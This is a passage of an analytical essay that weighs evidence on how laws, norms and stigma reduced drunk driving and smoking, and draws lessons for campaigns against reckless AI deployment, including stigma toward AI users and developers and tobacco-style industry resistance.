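Chemists then worked out how drinking affects blood alcohol concentration, and engineers built machines to estimate it from a person's breath. Researchers compared drivers who had crashed with others on the same roads at the same times, and showed that the risk of a crash rises with blood alcohol. Legislators could therefore make it an offence to drive above a certain concentration, however well the driver seemed to be coping, which gave police a clear limit to enforce. Swedish law had required a doctor to examine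 each suspect, but under the new kind of law a blood test was enough.

In the United States, the numerical alcohol limit never fully replaced older descriptions of drunkenness. The Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so officers at a checkpoint can stop every car but can test only drivers who seem impaired. Voas and Fell report that officers miss about half of the drivers over the limit. In some states, as many as 71% of arrested drivers refuse the test and accept a suspended licence instead. Where to set the limit is also disputed. The British government has proposed lowering England's limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, a change that *Cutting the drink drive limit won't save lives* (2026) opposes.

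The legal limit is also of little use at a party, because guests can't see one another's blood alcohol. The norm that Harvard promoted was stricter than the law but much easier for friends to enforce, because they could see whether the person holding the car keys had a beer.

### Dividing up the decline

In 1982, 35% of drivers in fatal crashes had a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08. By 1997 only 20% did, and the figure then barely changed through 2005. In *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, a study for NHTSA, Dang (2008) used the records of nearly 1.4 million drivers to try to explain both the decline and the levelling off.

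Dang used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the probability of something that either happens or doesn't. It works with odds, the probability that a driver was over 0.08 divided by the probability that he wasn't. If *p* is the probability, the model is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the driver, the crash or the state's laws, and each *b* measures how much that fact matters. The left-hand side is a logarithm, so each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. For example, the odds that a driver was over 0.08 were about five times as high at night as by day, and about twice as high for men as for women.

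Dang illustrates the model with a 27-year-old man who crashed on a rural road in Alaska at noon on a Sunday in 1995. The formula gives a probability of 26% that he was over 0.08. If Alaska had still had its 1981 laws, the probability would have been 31%, and if Alaskans had also drunk as much beer as in 1982, 32%. (Dang's own figures for him are higher because the example reports odds as if they were probabilities. The national results do not have this problem.)

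Dang made the same kind of calculation for every driver and averaged the results for each year. If nothing had changed since the start of 1982, the predicted share of drivers with a blood alcohol concentration over 0.08 would have stayed at 34.9%. With only demographic changes included, the predicted share fell to 27.4% by 1998. Adding the change in alcohol consumption lowered the 1998 prediction to 26.9%, and adding new state laws as well lowered it to 21.4%.

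The total fall is 0.135. Demographics account for 0.075 of it, or 56%, consumption for 0.005, or 4%, and laws for 0.055, or 41%. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The demographic share is large because the baby boomers were growing older. Drivers in fatal crashes were most likely to be drunk at about age 22, and the first large group of boomers turned 35 in 1982. Women, who are less likely to drive drunk, were also driving more. Their average annual mileage rose by 59% between 1983 and 1995, compared with 19% for men. Both changes had mostly ended by the late 1990s, when drunk driving stopped falling. Most of the laws were also in place by then. The total for five types of law, counting each type once per state, rose from 36 in 1982 to 204 in 1997 but only to 245 by 2005.

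The minimum drinking age of 21 had the largest effect of any law. Dang estimates that it cut the involvement of drunk drivers under 21 in fatal crashes by 47%. The laws that applied to all ages each cut drunk drivers' involvement by 8% or 9%. Dang warns that the method isn't ideal for judging individual laws.

### Why the order matters

These percentages depend on the order in which Dang added the factors. A law that cuts the odds of drunk driving by a fixed proportion prevents more of it when it is more common. Dang added the laws last, after accounting for the reduction due to the ageing of the population, which makes the laws look less important.

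If Dang had added the laws first, the same proportional effect would have lowered the original 0.349 to about 0.284, accounting for 48% of the total fall. Consumption would still have accounted for 4%, and demographics, now added last, for only 48%. Dang avoids this problem by dividing up the logarithm of the odds, where each factor contributes the same amount in any order.

| Factor | Demographics first | Laws first | Logarithm of the odds |
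|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56% | 48% | 52% |
| Alcohol consumption | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| State laws | 41% | 48% | 44% |

The differences are modest, and demographics account for about half of the predicted fall in every version. Crediting the whole decline in drunk driving to campaigns and laws therefore probably overstates their effect by about a factor of two.

### What the calculation leaves out

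The table has no row for norms. Dang wanted to include activism by counting the chapters of MADD and its student counterpart in each state and year, but the figures were not readily available. MADD alone grew from two chapters in 1980 to 300 in 47 states by 1984. Dang suggests that the effects of activism and enforcement are "implicitly present" in the estimates for laws, because publicity and policing helped make the laws effective.

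If so, the 44% combines at least three effects. A new law may have frightened drivers, MADD may have made them ashamed in the same months, and the law may also have convinced them that other people disapproved, as Cooter's theory would predict. The model cannot separate these effects when they occur in the same states at the same time. Even a separate figure for activism would not settle how much MADD mattered. If a state passed a law only because MADD demanded it, both MADD and the law deserve credit for the lives saved.

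The demographic share may even include some of the effect of changed norms. Dang included the time of day, the day of the week and the type of road in that category. Drunk drivers crash mostly at night, so a campaign that persuaded them not to drive would reduce the proportion of fatal crashes that happen at night. The model would then count part of the campaign's effect as a change in when crashes happened.

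The model also underestimates the decline. Between 1982 and 1997, the share of drivers over 0.08 fell by 15 percentage points, while the model predicted a fall of 12. Changed norms could explain the other three points, but so could other factors that Dang did not measure.

A rival analysis, Grant's (2010) *The Dynamics of Drinking and Driving in the U.S*, attributes much less of the decline to laws. It covers the proportion of drivers in fatal accidents who had been drinking at all, from 1975 to 2004. It estimates that seven laws together explained only one-sixth of the decline, and that "social forces" had over twice as large an effect. Drum (2017), in *Drunk Driving Followup Mystery Solved*, takes these forces to mean stigma, and calculates that stigma caused about half of the decline not due to demographics. His interpretation is plausible but too specific, since social forces could include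 other changes, such as a growing interest in health and fitness.

Dang and Grant studied different years, laws and levels of drinking, so their figures are not directly comparable. Their estimates of the effect of laws vary widely, from one-sixth to more than two-fifths of the decline. Norms could have mattered a great deal, but there is not enough evidence to say how much.

### Who became a designated driver

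The designated driver campaign looks more successful in other data. *Jay Winsten and the Designated Driver Campaign*, a Harvard case study (Koh and Yatsko, 2017), reports that alcohol-related traffic deaths fell by 25% between 1988 and 1992, from 23,641 to 17,699. Other traffic deaths fell by only 5%. Safer cars or better hospitals are unlikely to explain the larger drop, because both would also have saved sober people.

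New laws may also have contributed to the decline. In 1990, for example, California lowered its limit to 0.08 and began suspending the licences of drivers who failed a breath test without waiting for a conviction. Dang cites a study that found a 12% fall in alcohol-related deaths there after the two changes. Koh and Yatsko accept that they cannot reach a definitive judgement without an unexposed group for comparison.

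They consider the national roadside surveys perhaps the strongest evidence for the campaign. On weekend nights in 1986 and 1996, police officers directed randomly chosen drivers to interviewers, who asked them for a confidential breath test. The proportion with any alcohol in their blood fell from 25.9% to 16.9%. The proportion who called themselves designated drivers rose from 5% to 24.7%, and two-thirds of the designated drivers in 1996 had drunk nothing.

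The full results are less impressive. Voas, Wells and colleagues (2000), in *Drinking and Driving in the United States*, divided the drivers by how much they had drunk:

| Blood alcohol concentration | 1986 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | 74.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.005 to 0.049 | 17.6% | 9.2% |
| 0.050 to 0.099 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.100 or above | 3.2% | 2.8% |

Almost the entire fall was among people with a blood alcohol concentration below 0.05, who were under the legal limit in every state. The two small decreases above that level were not statistically significant. Many people evidently stopped driving home after a beer or two, which is a change in custom. But this can't explain much of the fall in deaths, because 82% of the drinking drivers in fatal crashes in 1996 were above 0.08, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drunk Driving*.

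The growth in designated drivers may also partly reflect a new label rather than new behaviour. Someone who never drank at parties in 1986 could have kept the same habit and called himself a designated driver by 1996. Even so, the custom has lasted. In 2008, 72% of Americans aged 21 to 24 said they had been a designated driver in the past year, although most of them were small children when the campaign began.

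### Media campaigns pooled

Other campaigns against drunk driving have had comparison areas. Yadav and Kobayashi's *A systematic review* (2015) found 19 studies of media campaigns that measured crashes, injuries or deaths. In the studies that tried to isolate the effect of the media, the median reduction was 15.1%. In those where police had also stepped up enforcement and the researchers had not separated its effect from that of the media, the median reduction was 8.6%, and the results ranged from a 36.4% reduction to a 14.6% increase.

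Yadav and Kobayashi then pooled the seven studies that reported enough data to calculate a relative risk, which here is the risk that a crash involved alcohol after a campaign divided by the risk before it. The pooled relative risk was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.06. The best estimate is therefore no effect, though the data are compatible with anything from a 6% reduction to a 6% increase.

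The medians and the pooled figure can differ this much because they summarise different evidence. The pooled figure comes from fewer studies, but it uses a more consistent measure and gives more weight to the more precise studies. A median gives every study equal weight, including one in Vermont in the 1970s that compared 20 fatal crashes with 19. The studies behind the medians also used different outcomes, from serious injuries among teenagers to all crashes at night.

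Some of the favourable results look fragile. During a campaign in Wichita, night-time crashes that killed or incapacitated young people fell by 7%, while in Omaha, the comparison city, they rose by 12%. The reported benefit of 19% therefore came mostly from the increase in Omaha. In New Zealand, a campaign aimed mainly at people aged 18 to 24 seemed to have no effect on men under 35, but a large one on older men and on women. Young men could have ignored the advertisements while everyone else listened, but something else could also have been making the other groups safer.

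The pooled result is strong evidence that a typical campaign won't reduce crashes by 15%. It is weaker evidence against the effectiveness of MADD or Harvard's campaign, since most of the studies covered a few months or years in one place. A norm that spreads through television series and from older friends to younger ones might take longer to affect crashes, and would spread beyond the area studied.

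### Did deterrence come first?

Nick Cowen argues in *How the war on drunk driving was won* (Works in Progress, 2024) that punishment started the decline and norms then sustained it. When police catch more drunk drivers, some people stop driving drunk out of fear. Drunk driving becomes rarer and therefore less normal, so anyone who still does it faces more disapproval, which Cowen calls a "moral cost". This leads more people to stop, which makes drunk driving rarer still.

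Cowen thinks this worked because most drunk drivers were "conditional offenders", respectable people who broke the law only while their friends did too. His grandfather, a doctor, drove home drunk from the opera, as did judges and professors. He cut down after a police officer stopped and breathalysed him, although he passed the test. Cowen's explanation is close to Bicchieri's account of social norms, but it adds police stops as the reason people's expectations changed.

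The best evidence for deterrence that Cowen cites is a study of more than half a million tests in Washington State. Drivers who tested just above the 0.08 limit were much like those who tested just below it, but only those above it faced punishment. About 10% of the drivers above the limit were later caught driving drunk, compared with 12% of those below it. This is good evidence that punishment changes the behaviour of the people punished, but it does not show that their friends became more disapproving of drunk driving.

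Cowen infers the role of norms from the size of the decline, which he considers far too large for deterrence alone to explain. In Britain, drunk driving deaths fell 85%, from 1,450 in 1980 to 220 in 2020. But by his own figures, other road deaths fell about 72% over the same period. If drunk driving deaths had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 410 in 2020. Safer cars, better hospitals and other changes that also protected sober people could therefore account for most of the British decline, leaving deterrence and norms to explain the rest. Cowen mentions cars and hospitals but gives them too little weight.

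The order of events also differs between countries. Britain set a legal limit in 1967, and its police increased breath tests from 100,000 in 1971 to 800,000 in 1998, which fits Cowen's account well. In the United States, activists were demanding tougher laws before most states passed them. Cowen could reply that the norm took hold only once the laws were in force, but some people must already have disapproved of drunk driving strongly enough to campaign for those laws.

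Yanovitzky (2000), in *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*, compared American news stories about drunk driving from 1978 to 1995 with changes in policy, attitudes and behaviour. Activists helped to put drunk driving in the news, though they had no more influence over coverage than policymakers did. Policymakers then tended to adopt the solutions that the news stories had advocated. Coverage by itself added only a little to social disapproval, and it affected driving mainly through laws and norms, with no clear direct effect. His yearly comparisons had only 17 or 18 data points, too few to establish firmly what caused what.

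Enforcement and publicity probably depend on each other too much for either to deserve all the credit for the decline. Drivers respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, and they learn about police checkpoints largely from the news. Voas and Fell cite a study in which strong news coverage doubled the effect of an enforcement programme on alcohol-related crashes. They also cite a review of ten American studies in which checkpoints reduced such crashes by an average of 20%, even though police caught few drivers at them.

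One of Cowen's examples shows how a campaign based on disapproval alone can fail. When he was young, notices everywhere compared downloading films to theft. He and his friends ignored them because they knew that ordinary downloaders were seldom punished, and many of his friends still see nothing wrong with it. A Montana campaign in 2002 and 2003 had some success without new penalties by telling young adults that four in five of their peers did not drink and drive. Compared with young adults in another part of the state, they became more likely to report using designated drivers, and alcohol-related road deaths fell slightly. But Montana already had laws against drunk driving, so the campaign did not have to create a norm that nobody enforced.

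### The drivers who changed least

Koh and Yatsko conclude that social drinkers made most of the progress, while problem drinkers and alcoholics were "highly resistant to change". The roadside surveys seem to support this conclusion, but their samples were too small to confirm it. Only about 90 drivers in the 1986 sample had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10 or above, and the margin of error was so wide that the share of such drivers could have halved by 1996 without the researchers detecting it.

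Crash records suggest that heavy drinkers changed their behavior somewhat. The share of drivers in fatal crashes with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 fell from 30% in 1986 to 22% in 1996. If only light drinkers had stopped driving after drinking, the average blood alcohol level of the drinking drivers who still crashed would have risen, but Grant found that it stayed about the same. This is only a rough check, because light drinkers were already a small part of that group. Heavy drinkers probably changed less than light drinkers, but more than the roadside surveys alone would suggest.

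Progress has stopped in recent years. NHTSA counted 10,497 deaths in alcohol-impaired driving crashes in 2016, or 28% of all traffic deaths, and both figures were higher in 2024. If disapproval kept making drunk driving rarer and rarity kept increasing disapproval, the decline should have continued. Cowen expects this feedback to run out eventually because some "persistent offenders" care little about what others think. A campaign against reckless AI deployment could stall in the same way if it mainly persuaded developers who were already fairly careful and had little effect on the one most likely to cause a disaster.

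Penalties may work better than further disapproval on people who still drive drunk. *A structural analysis of U.S. drunk driving policy* (Grant, 2016) supports large penalties at very high alcohol concentrations but not lower legal limits, which mostly affect people who have drunk less. Some courts also order offenders to install an ignition interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, even if the driver's friends would have let him drive.

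## Interviews and surveys on who bears the stigma

Some people keep smoking despite disapproval, and some quit too late to avoid cancer. Stigma does little to help either group, but both have to live with it. Smoking rates do not measure this harm, so researchers have asked smokers and patients about it directly. Interviews can reveal harms that researchers did not anticipate, but surveys are needed to estimate how common those harms are, and they cover only what researchers ask about.

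### Shame and secrecy among smokers

Sæbø and Lund (2024) report in *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* that 59.1% of 7,792 Norwegians agreed that "most people think less of a person who smokes". Smokers who planned to quit agreed more than anyone else. Disapproval may have prompted their plans, but people who already want to quit may also notice disapproval more. In an earlier study that Voigt cites, only 38% of smokers agreed with the same statement.

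Some smokers come to share other people's low opinion of them, which researchers call self-stigma. *The downside of tobacco control?* (Evans-Polce, Castaldelli-Maia and colleagues, 2015) reviews the research on it. In PsyPost's *Anti-smoking messages can make it harder for people to quit*, Evans-Polce said that the consequences included stronger intentions to quit, but also more stress and greater resistance to quitting.

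Shame can also keep people from getting help. In *I'm not strong enough; I'm not good enough*, an interview study of poorer smokers, participants were ashamed of having failed to quit and of needing support. One ex-smoker described a call from a telephone help line as "just shameful". California's denormalization programme also offered a help line, so any shame the campaign caused could have kept smokers from using it. Smokers who feel stigmatised may also hide their smoking from their doctors, who then cannot offer them treatment.

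Poorer people bear more of the stigma because more of them smoke. *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation* (Lucherini, Rooke and Amos, 2018) reports smoking rates of 35% in the most deprived areas of Scotland and 11% in the least deprived. It is less clear whether a poor smoker feels more stigma than a rich one. Voigt cites one study in which poorer smokers were more likely to accept others' low opinion of them, and others in which they perceived less disapproval, perhaps because more of the people around them smoked. But employers can still refuse to hire them, and the World Health Organization adopted such a policy, partly to help denormalise tobacco.

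### Blaming people with lung cancer

The review *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* describes a study of lung cancer patients in which 51.2% agreed that people generally see the disease as self-inflicted. Nearly 20% had been told they deserved it. Patients who never smoked also report stigma because people assume they smoked, according to *Decreasing Smoking but Increasing Stigma?* (Riley, Ulrich and colleagues, 2017).

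Riley and colleagues also cite research linking stigma to delays in seeking medical care, and a delay gives a tumour more time to spread. Another review, *Tobacco Use, Stigma, and Coping in Lung Cancer*, reports that patients who felt more stigma at the start of a study became more distressed over the next three to six months. The timing suggests that stigma causes some of the distress, but people prone to depression may also be quicker to feel blamed.

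Screening could find lung cancers earlier if people are willing to attend. *As for stigma?*, an Australian interview study, takes its title from a participant who doubted they would tell a next-door neighbour about going for a scan. Yet the participants mostly accepted anti-smoking measures, and one called the added stigma "a necessary evil". In another Australian project, *Reducing Stigma in Lung Cancer Screening*, patients and health professionals pointed out that people now old enough for screening started smoking when it was normal. These people may therefore be blamed under a norm that did not exist when they started.

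### Three norms and 1,348 Australian smokers

Disapproval might be worthwhile even if it harms smokers, provided it helps them quit. Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours*, tested this by surveying 1,348 smokers in the state of Victoria by telephone twice, about a week apart. In the first call, 64% said that their closest friends and family disapproved of their smoking (an injunctive norm), and 11% lived with someone who had recently quit (a descriptive norm). The 31% who felt embarrassed to tell people they smoked had probably internalised the norm against smoking, in Cooter's sense of making it their own.

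The team then compared what smokers did over the following week, adjusting for addiction, cigarette prices, exposure to anti-smoking advertisements and, where possible, what each smoker had said about quitting in the first call. The table gives odds ratios. For example, the odds of trying to quit were 2.15 times as high among smokers who felt embarrassed as among those who did not.

| Reported in the first call | Had set a firm date to quit | Tried to quit | Sought help to quit |
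|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family disapprove | 2.19 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| Feels embarrassed | 2.38 | 2.15 | 1.18 |
| Lives with a recent quitter | 3.32 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

All three norms were significantly linked to setting a quit date, but only embarrassment was linked to trying to quit. None was clearly linked, positively or negatively, to seeking help. This slightly eases the concern that stigma keeps smokers away from treatment, though a week is a short time to seek it.

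Schoenaker and colleagues found that disapproval helped poorer and richer smokers about equally, and concluded that there is no reason to worry about harm to either group. The results do not support so firm a conclusion, because only about eight of the 314 poorest smokers tried to quit during the week, compared with 33 of the 452 richest. With so few attempts, the study could easily have missed a large difference in how disapproval affected the two groups.

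Among the poorest smokers, disapproval seemed more strongly linked to confidence about quitting, and living with a recent quitter seemed more strongly linked to giving quitting a higher priority. But the team made 21 comparisons between rich and poor, covering seven outcomes for each of three norms, and counted any difference that would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. About two such differences would be expected even if the norms affected everyone equally.

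The study also cannot show whether anyone quit for good, since fewer than 3% were not smoking at the second call. Schoenaker and colleagues mention a longer study in which Mexican smokers who thought society was increasingly marginalising smokers were less likely to quit successfully. This pattern did not appear among smokers in Uruguay. Embarrassment may therefore prompt smokers to try to quit without helping them succeed.

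### Can stigma be justified?

During the AIDS epidemic, public health workers came to see stigma as an obstacle because marginalising people with HIV could undermine prevention. Bayer and Stuber (2006), in *Tobacco control, stigma, and public health*, noted that the anti-smoking movement had nevertheless helped to stigmatise smokers, and asked whether this was wrong. In a passage that Voigt quotes, they answered that it depends on how severe the stigma is. They distinguished making smokers uncomfortable from isolating them, and limiting where they may smoke from denying them jobs, insurance or a choice of where to live.

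Bayer later defended the use of stigma more directly. He conceded that stigmatising campaigns may impose unfair burdens in the short term, but argued that, if they work, they could greatly benefit "the very people they burden". This is a serious argument, because poorer people smoke more and so have more to gain from quitting. A campaign that avoided stigmatising them could leave them to die younger than richer people.

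Bell and colleagues, whom Voigt also quotes, reply that denormalization will probably widen the health gap between classes. They think it encourages people to see health care as a privilege that smokers have forfeited. If a poor smoker loses a job or is denied an operation because of stigma, denormalization damages the health it was supposed to protect. Voigt adds that there is no common scale for weighing shame and inequality against longer lives.

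Better data would help even without a common scale. Riley and colleagues cite estimates that the federal "Tips from Former Smokers" campaign led 1.64 million Americans to try to quit, and that 100,000 of them would succeed. About 16 million Americans were living with smoking-related diseases and could have seen the same advertisements. If the advertisements led 1% of them to put off seeing a doctor, that would be 160,000 people, more than the 100,000 expected to quit. The true figure could be close to zero, but Riley and colleagues knew of no attempt by its organisers to find out whether the campaign made patients feel more stigmatised.

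Bayer's argument is strongest for smokers who can still quit and have help doing so. It gives no reason to blame patients who quit years ago or never smoked.

### Why some ethicists would blame the industry

Voigt and Riley's team both prefer campaigns that direct blame at tobacco companies. Such campaigns can turn smokers' guilt into anger at the companies, and they do not ask the public to think less of people who are poor, addicted or ill. Voigt responds to the objection that a government should not attack an industry whose product is legal. Governments already tax cigarettes, restrict their advertising and require health warnings, she replies, and she doubts that criticising the companies interferes more.

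This is mainly an argument about harm and fairness. Evaluations of "truth" and similar campaigns left it unclear whether attacking the industry reduces smoking more than other messages do. But if two messages work about equally well, campaigners have good reason to choose the one that shames fewer vulnerable people. Voigt also sees promise in correcting people's beliefs about how common smoking is, but later trials of such messages on other health behaviours have been disappointing.

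### The social cost of using AI

Researchers have measured disapproval of people who use AI more often than disapproval of people who build it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. They found that people expect others to think them less competent and motivated if they use AI at work, and that others do judge them this way.

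In one experiment described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help, and rated those who used AI as lazier and less competent than the others. In another, 1,718 people chose between job candidates. People who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who did. A final experiment found no penalty for using AI when the job was digital and clearly suited to it. The participants were judging strangers from short descriptions, so the penalty may be weaker among colleagues.

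Some people will pay to punish AI users. In Niszczota and Grützner's *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people counted emojis in pictures for a £1 bonus, and some of them could look up an AI model's answers. A second group of 491 people could then spend their own money to destroy part of the counters' bonuses. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every picture, compared with about 10% for someone who had no access to it. This cost them about 7p each time, so the experiment shows hostility but not a willingness to make large sacrifices.

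Niszczota and Grützner suggest that participants aimed the punishment at the users more than at the technology. Participants did tend to punish people they considered lazy, but the game could not really test that interpretation because participants had no way to punish the company that made the model.

Like smokers, AI users respond to disapproval with shame and secrecy. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students said they felt frustrated with themselves for using AI even when their course allowed it. One felt "caught red-handed" when the student beside her noticed her using it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) explains that freelancers have a particular reason to hide their AI use, because clients' reviews determine whether they get more work.

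The penalty for using AI may fade as more people use it. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that code reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they thought AI had helped with the code, and that the penalty was largest for women and older workers. According to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI to write code, to review identical code with different labels, and found no penalty for AI use. Some reviewers may have missed the label, and most of the research team worked for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people who use AI don't mind when others do.

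### Why shaming users may not affect developers

Cigarettes cause harm when people smoke them, so a campaign that shames smokers into quitting directly reduces that harm. But much of the danger from a reckless AI release does not depend on whether office workers are embarrassed to use chatbots. A model that helps someone attack a power grid, for example, endangers people who have never used AI.

Shaming users could still reduce developers' income, but it would cost a company that finished its safety tests as much as one that skipped them, so neither would have a new reason to test. If people hide their AI use instead of giving it up, developers may lose hardly any income. Secrecy would also make faults harder to discover. A nurse who secretly asks a chatbot about a dose and gets a dangerous answer cannot report it without revealing that she used the chatbot.

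Moral objections to AI as such have a similar weakness. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose them, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. They may be less stubborn in practice, but if they mean it, a developer cannot win them over by testing its models more carefully. The paper's first author, Oldemburgo de Mello, worries in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) that such critics are withdrawing from important discussions. Someone who rejects all AI also has little reason to find out which companies publish safety reports.

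### Disapproval and threats against AI staff

Directing disapproval at developers would avoid most of these problems. It would also be less unfair than stigmatising smokers, because engineers at frontier developers are well paid and can find other jobs more easily than a smoker can overcome an addiction. But Bayer and Stuber's distinction between mild and severe stigma still applies. Criticising an engineer for approving an untested release is mild by their standards. Miller imagines landlords turning against AI developers, and Bayer and Stuber consider losing the choice of where to live a severe burden.

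Developers, like smokers, can hide what they are criticized for. If campaigners condemn a company for a flaw that it disclosed in its safety report, the company has a reason to disclose less next time. Campaigners could reduce this risk by saving their harshest criticism for flaws that companies concealed or ignored.

Some hostility towards AI staff has gone beyond criticism. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that wants to ban the development of superhuman AI. Stop AI said in a statement that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It expelled him, disavowed his actions and warned the police that AI developers might be in danger. One case cannot show whether harsh language about developers makes violence more likely. But calling individual engineers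 evil gives an unstable supporter particular people to blame, and a campaign can oppose untested releases without doing that.

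## Industry resistance in company documents, court cases and political spending

Almost nobody opposed MADD, but cigarette makers fought the campaign against smoking for decades. Much of what researchers know about how they fought it comes from internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release. AI companies now face lawsuits that journalists compare with the tobacco cases, and some of the ways they influence politicians and the public resemble the cigarette makers' methods. But cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while several heads of AI companies have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Campaigners against reckless AI deployment may therefore have to prove something other than that the product is dangerous.

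### How cigarette makers spread doubt

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared that the government would restrict smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recounts that they decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. The next year, they and the public relations adviser John W. Hill set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use it to amplify sceptics and create controversy.

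This strategy did not require proof that cigarettes were safe, because smokers who wanted to keep smoking needed only a reason to think the question was still open. Calls for more research provided that reason.

The companies' papers are more damning about addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, that called the claim that nicotine is addictive "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". If smokers were addicted, the companies could not tell a court that smoking was a free choice. The companies routinely denied addiction throughout the 1980s. In 1997, after heavy losses in court, Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions".

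The public can read these documents largely because of how two lawsuits ended in 1998. Minnesota and a health insurer had sued the major tobacco companies, and the state's attorney general, Humphrey, made the release of millions of pages a condition of settling. According to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, the Master Settlement Agreement, which settled claims by 46 other states, required the companies to post the documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. A settlement for money alone would have kept most of them private. Japan Tobacco was not part of the agreement and never had to release its files this way.

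Courts took years to make the tobacco companies admit that they had deceived the public. The federal government sued them for racketeering in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered them to publish statements correcting their earlier claims. According to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, the statements first appeared on prime-time television and in major newspapers in November 2017.

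### Arguments against regulation

Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, reviewed 48 articles on how tobacco companies opposed limits on marketing between 1990 and 2013. They found 18 tactics and 17 arguments, many of which recurred in several countries. The most common argument, which they counted 20 times, was that a rule would infringe the companies' legal rights, such as trademarks or free speech. Companies argued ten times that there was too little evidence that a policy would work, and disputed the health effects of smoking only once, in Uzbekistan. At least in these disputes, the industry had mostly stopped questioning whether smoking was harmful and was instead questioning whether the policies would work.

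Tobacco companies often worked through outside people and groups. To keep Denmark opposed to a European ban on tobacco advertising, Philip Morris created a "Committee for Freedom of Commercial Expression" and recruited more than 50 prominent Danes, including a well-known architect. The company also gave money to American women's organisations, and one of them, American Women in Radio and Television, later wrote to Congress opposing a bill to restrict television advertising.

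Savell and colleagues warn that their counts are only a rough guide, because the counts depend on what earlier researchers chose to study. Savell and colleagues also could not establish which tactics worked best.

### Using the documents in advertisements

The "truth" campaign used some of these documents in its television advertising. In an advertisement called "Shredder", two young people park a wood chipper outside a tobacco company's offices and offer to destroy its embarrassing reports. They feed in one from 1981 that includes the sentence "Today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer", and another about smoking among sixth graders, who are about 11 years old. A company's own research was harder for it to dismiss than an activist's claim that it wanted children to smoke. The Newtown Bee quotes one state attorney general who praised the campaign for using "facts derived directly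 from the industry's own documents".

The tobacco companies had paid for this campaign under the Master Settlement Agreement, which provided $250 million for public education in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years. In return, they got some control over what the advertisements could contain. The American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth", could use the money only for advertisements about tobacco's addictiveness, health effects and social costs. The agreement also prohibited any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company.

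Lorillard, a cigarette maker, sued the foundation in February 2002 for breaking that rule. One advertisement it objected to was a recorded telephone call in which a dog walker offers to sell Lorillard his dogs' urine because it contains urea, a chemical also found in cigarettes. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation. The court defined vilification as a denunciation that is both unfounded and abusive or slanderous. The young people in the advertisements were mostly friendly, and Lorillard did not dispute that the reports in "Shredder" existed. The documents therefore made the campaign more convincing on television and helped protect it in court.

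The foundation did break the rule on its website, which let visitors fill in the blanks in a ready-made email and send it to tobacco company employees. Some visitors added obscenities. A lower court had found that these emails were personal attacks but ordered no remedy, because Lorillard had blocked them with a filter costing less than $1,000 and the foundation had removed the feature. The Supreme Court upheld that decision.

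Miller wants campaigners to call AI developers evil. A campaign funded like "truth" could not safely follow his advice, but it might lose little by ignoring it, since "truth" seems to have reduced youth smoking under these restrictions. The lawsuit was a bigger threat than the restrictions. Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reported that the suit could have shut down the foundation, and that the case and funding cuts had hampered the campaign. The education payments had ended in 2003, during the case.

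After tobacco companies lost cases in national courts against packaging rules in Australia and Uruguay, they challenged the same rules under international trade and investment agreements. Jarman (2019) concludes that governments cannot defend a regulation there on the grounds of industry denormalization alone, because singling out one industry is hard to justify under trade law. A government that restricts foreign AI developers could face a similar challenge, even if most of its citizens consider them reckless.

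### Similar methods in AI

Several critics think AI companies are copying the tobacco industry. Guest (2026) argues in *We've been here before!* that technology companies fund researchers and institutes, and that the resulting conflicts of interest often go unacknowledged. Guest cites Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares the influence of large technology companies on universities with that of tobacco companies. Such funding is a good reason to read a study carefully, but it doesn't show that the company wanted to mislead anyone. A developer that pays for research into its models' failures may want to fix them. Critics of the tobacco industry could prove that it intended to mislead because they had the industry's own plans.

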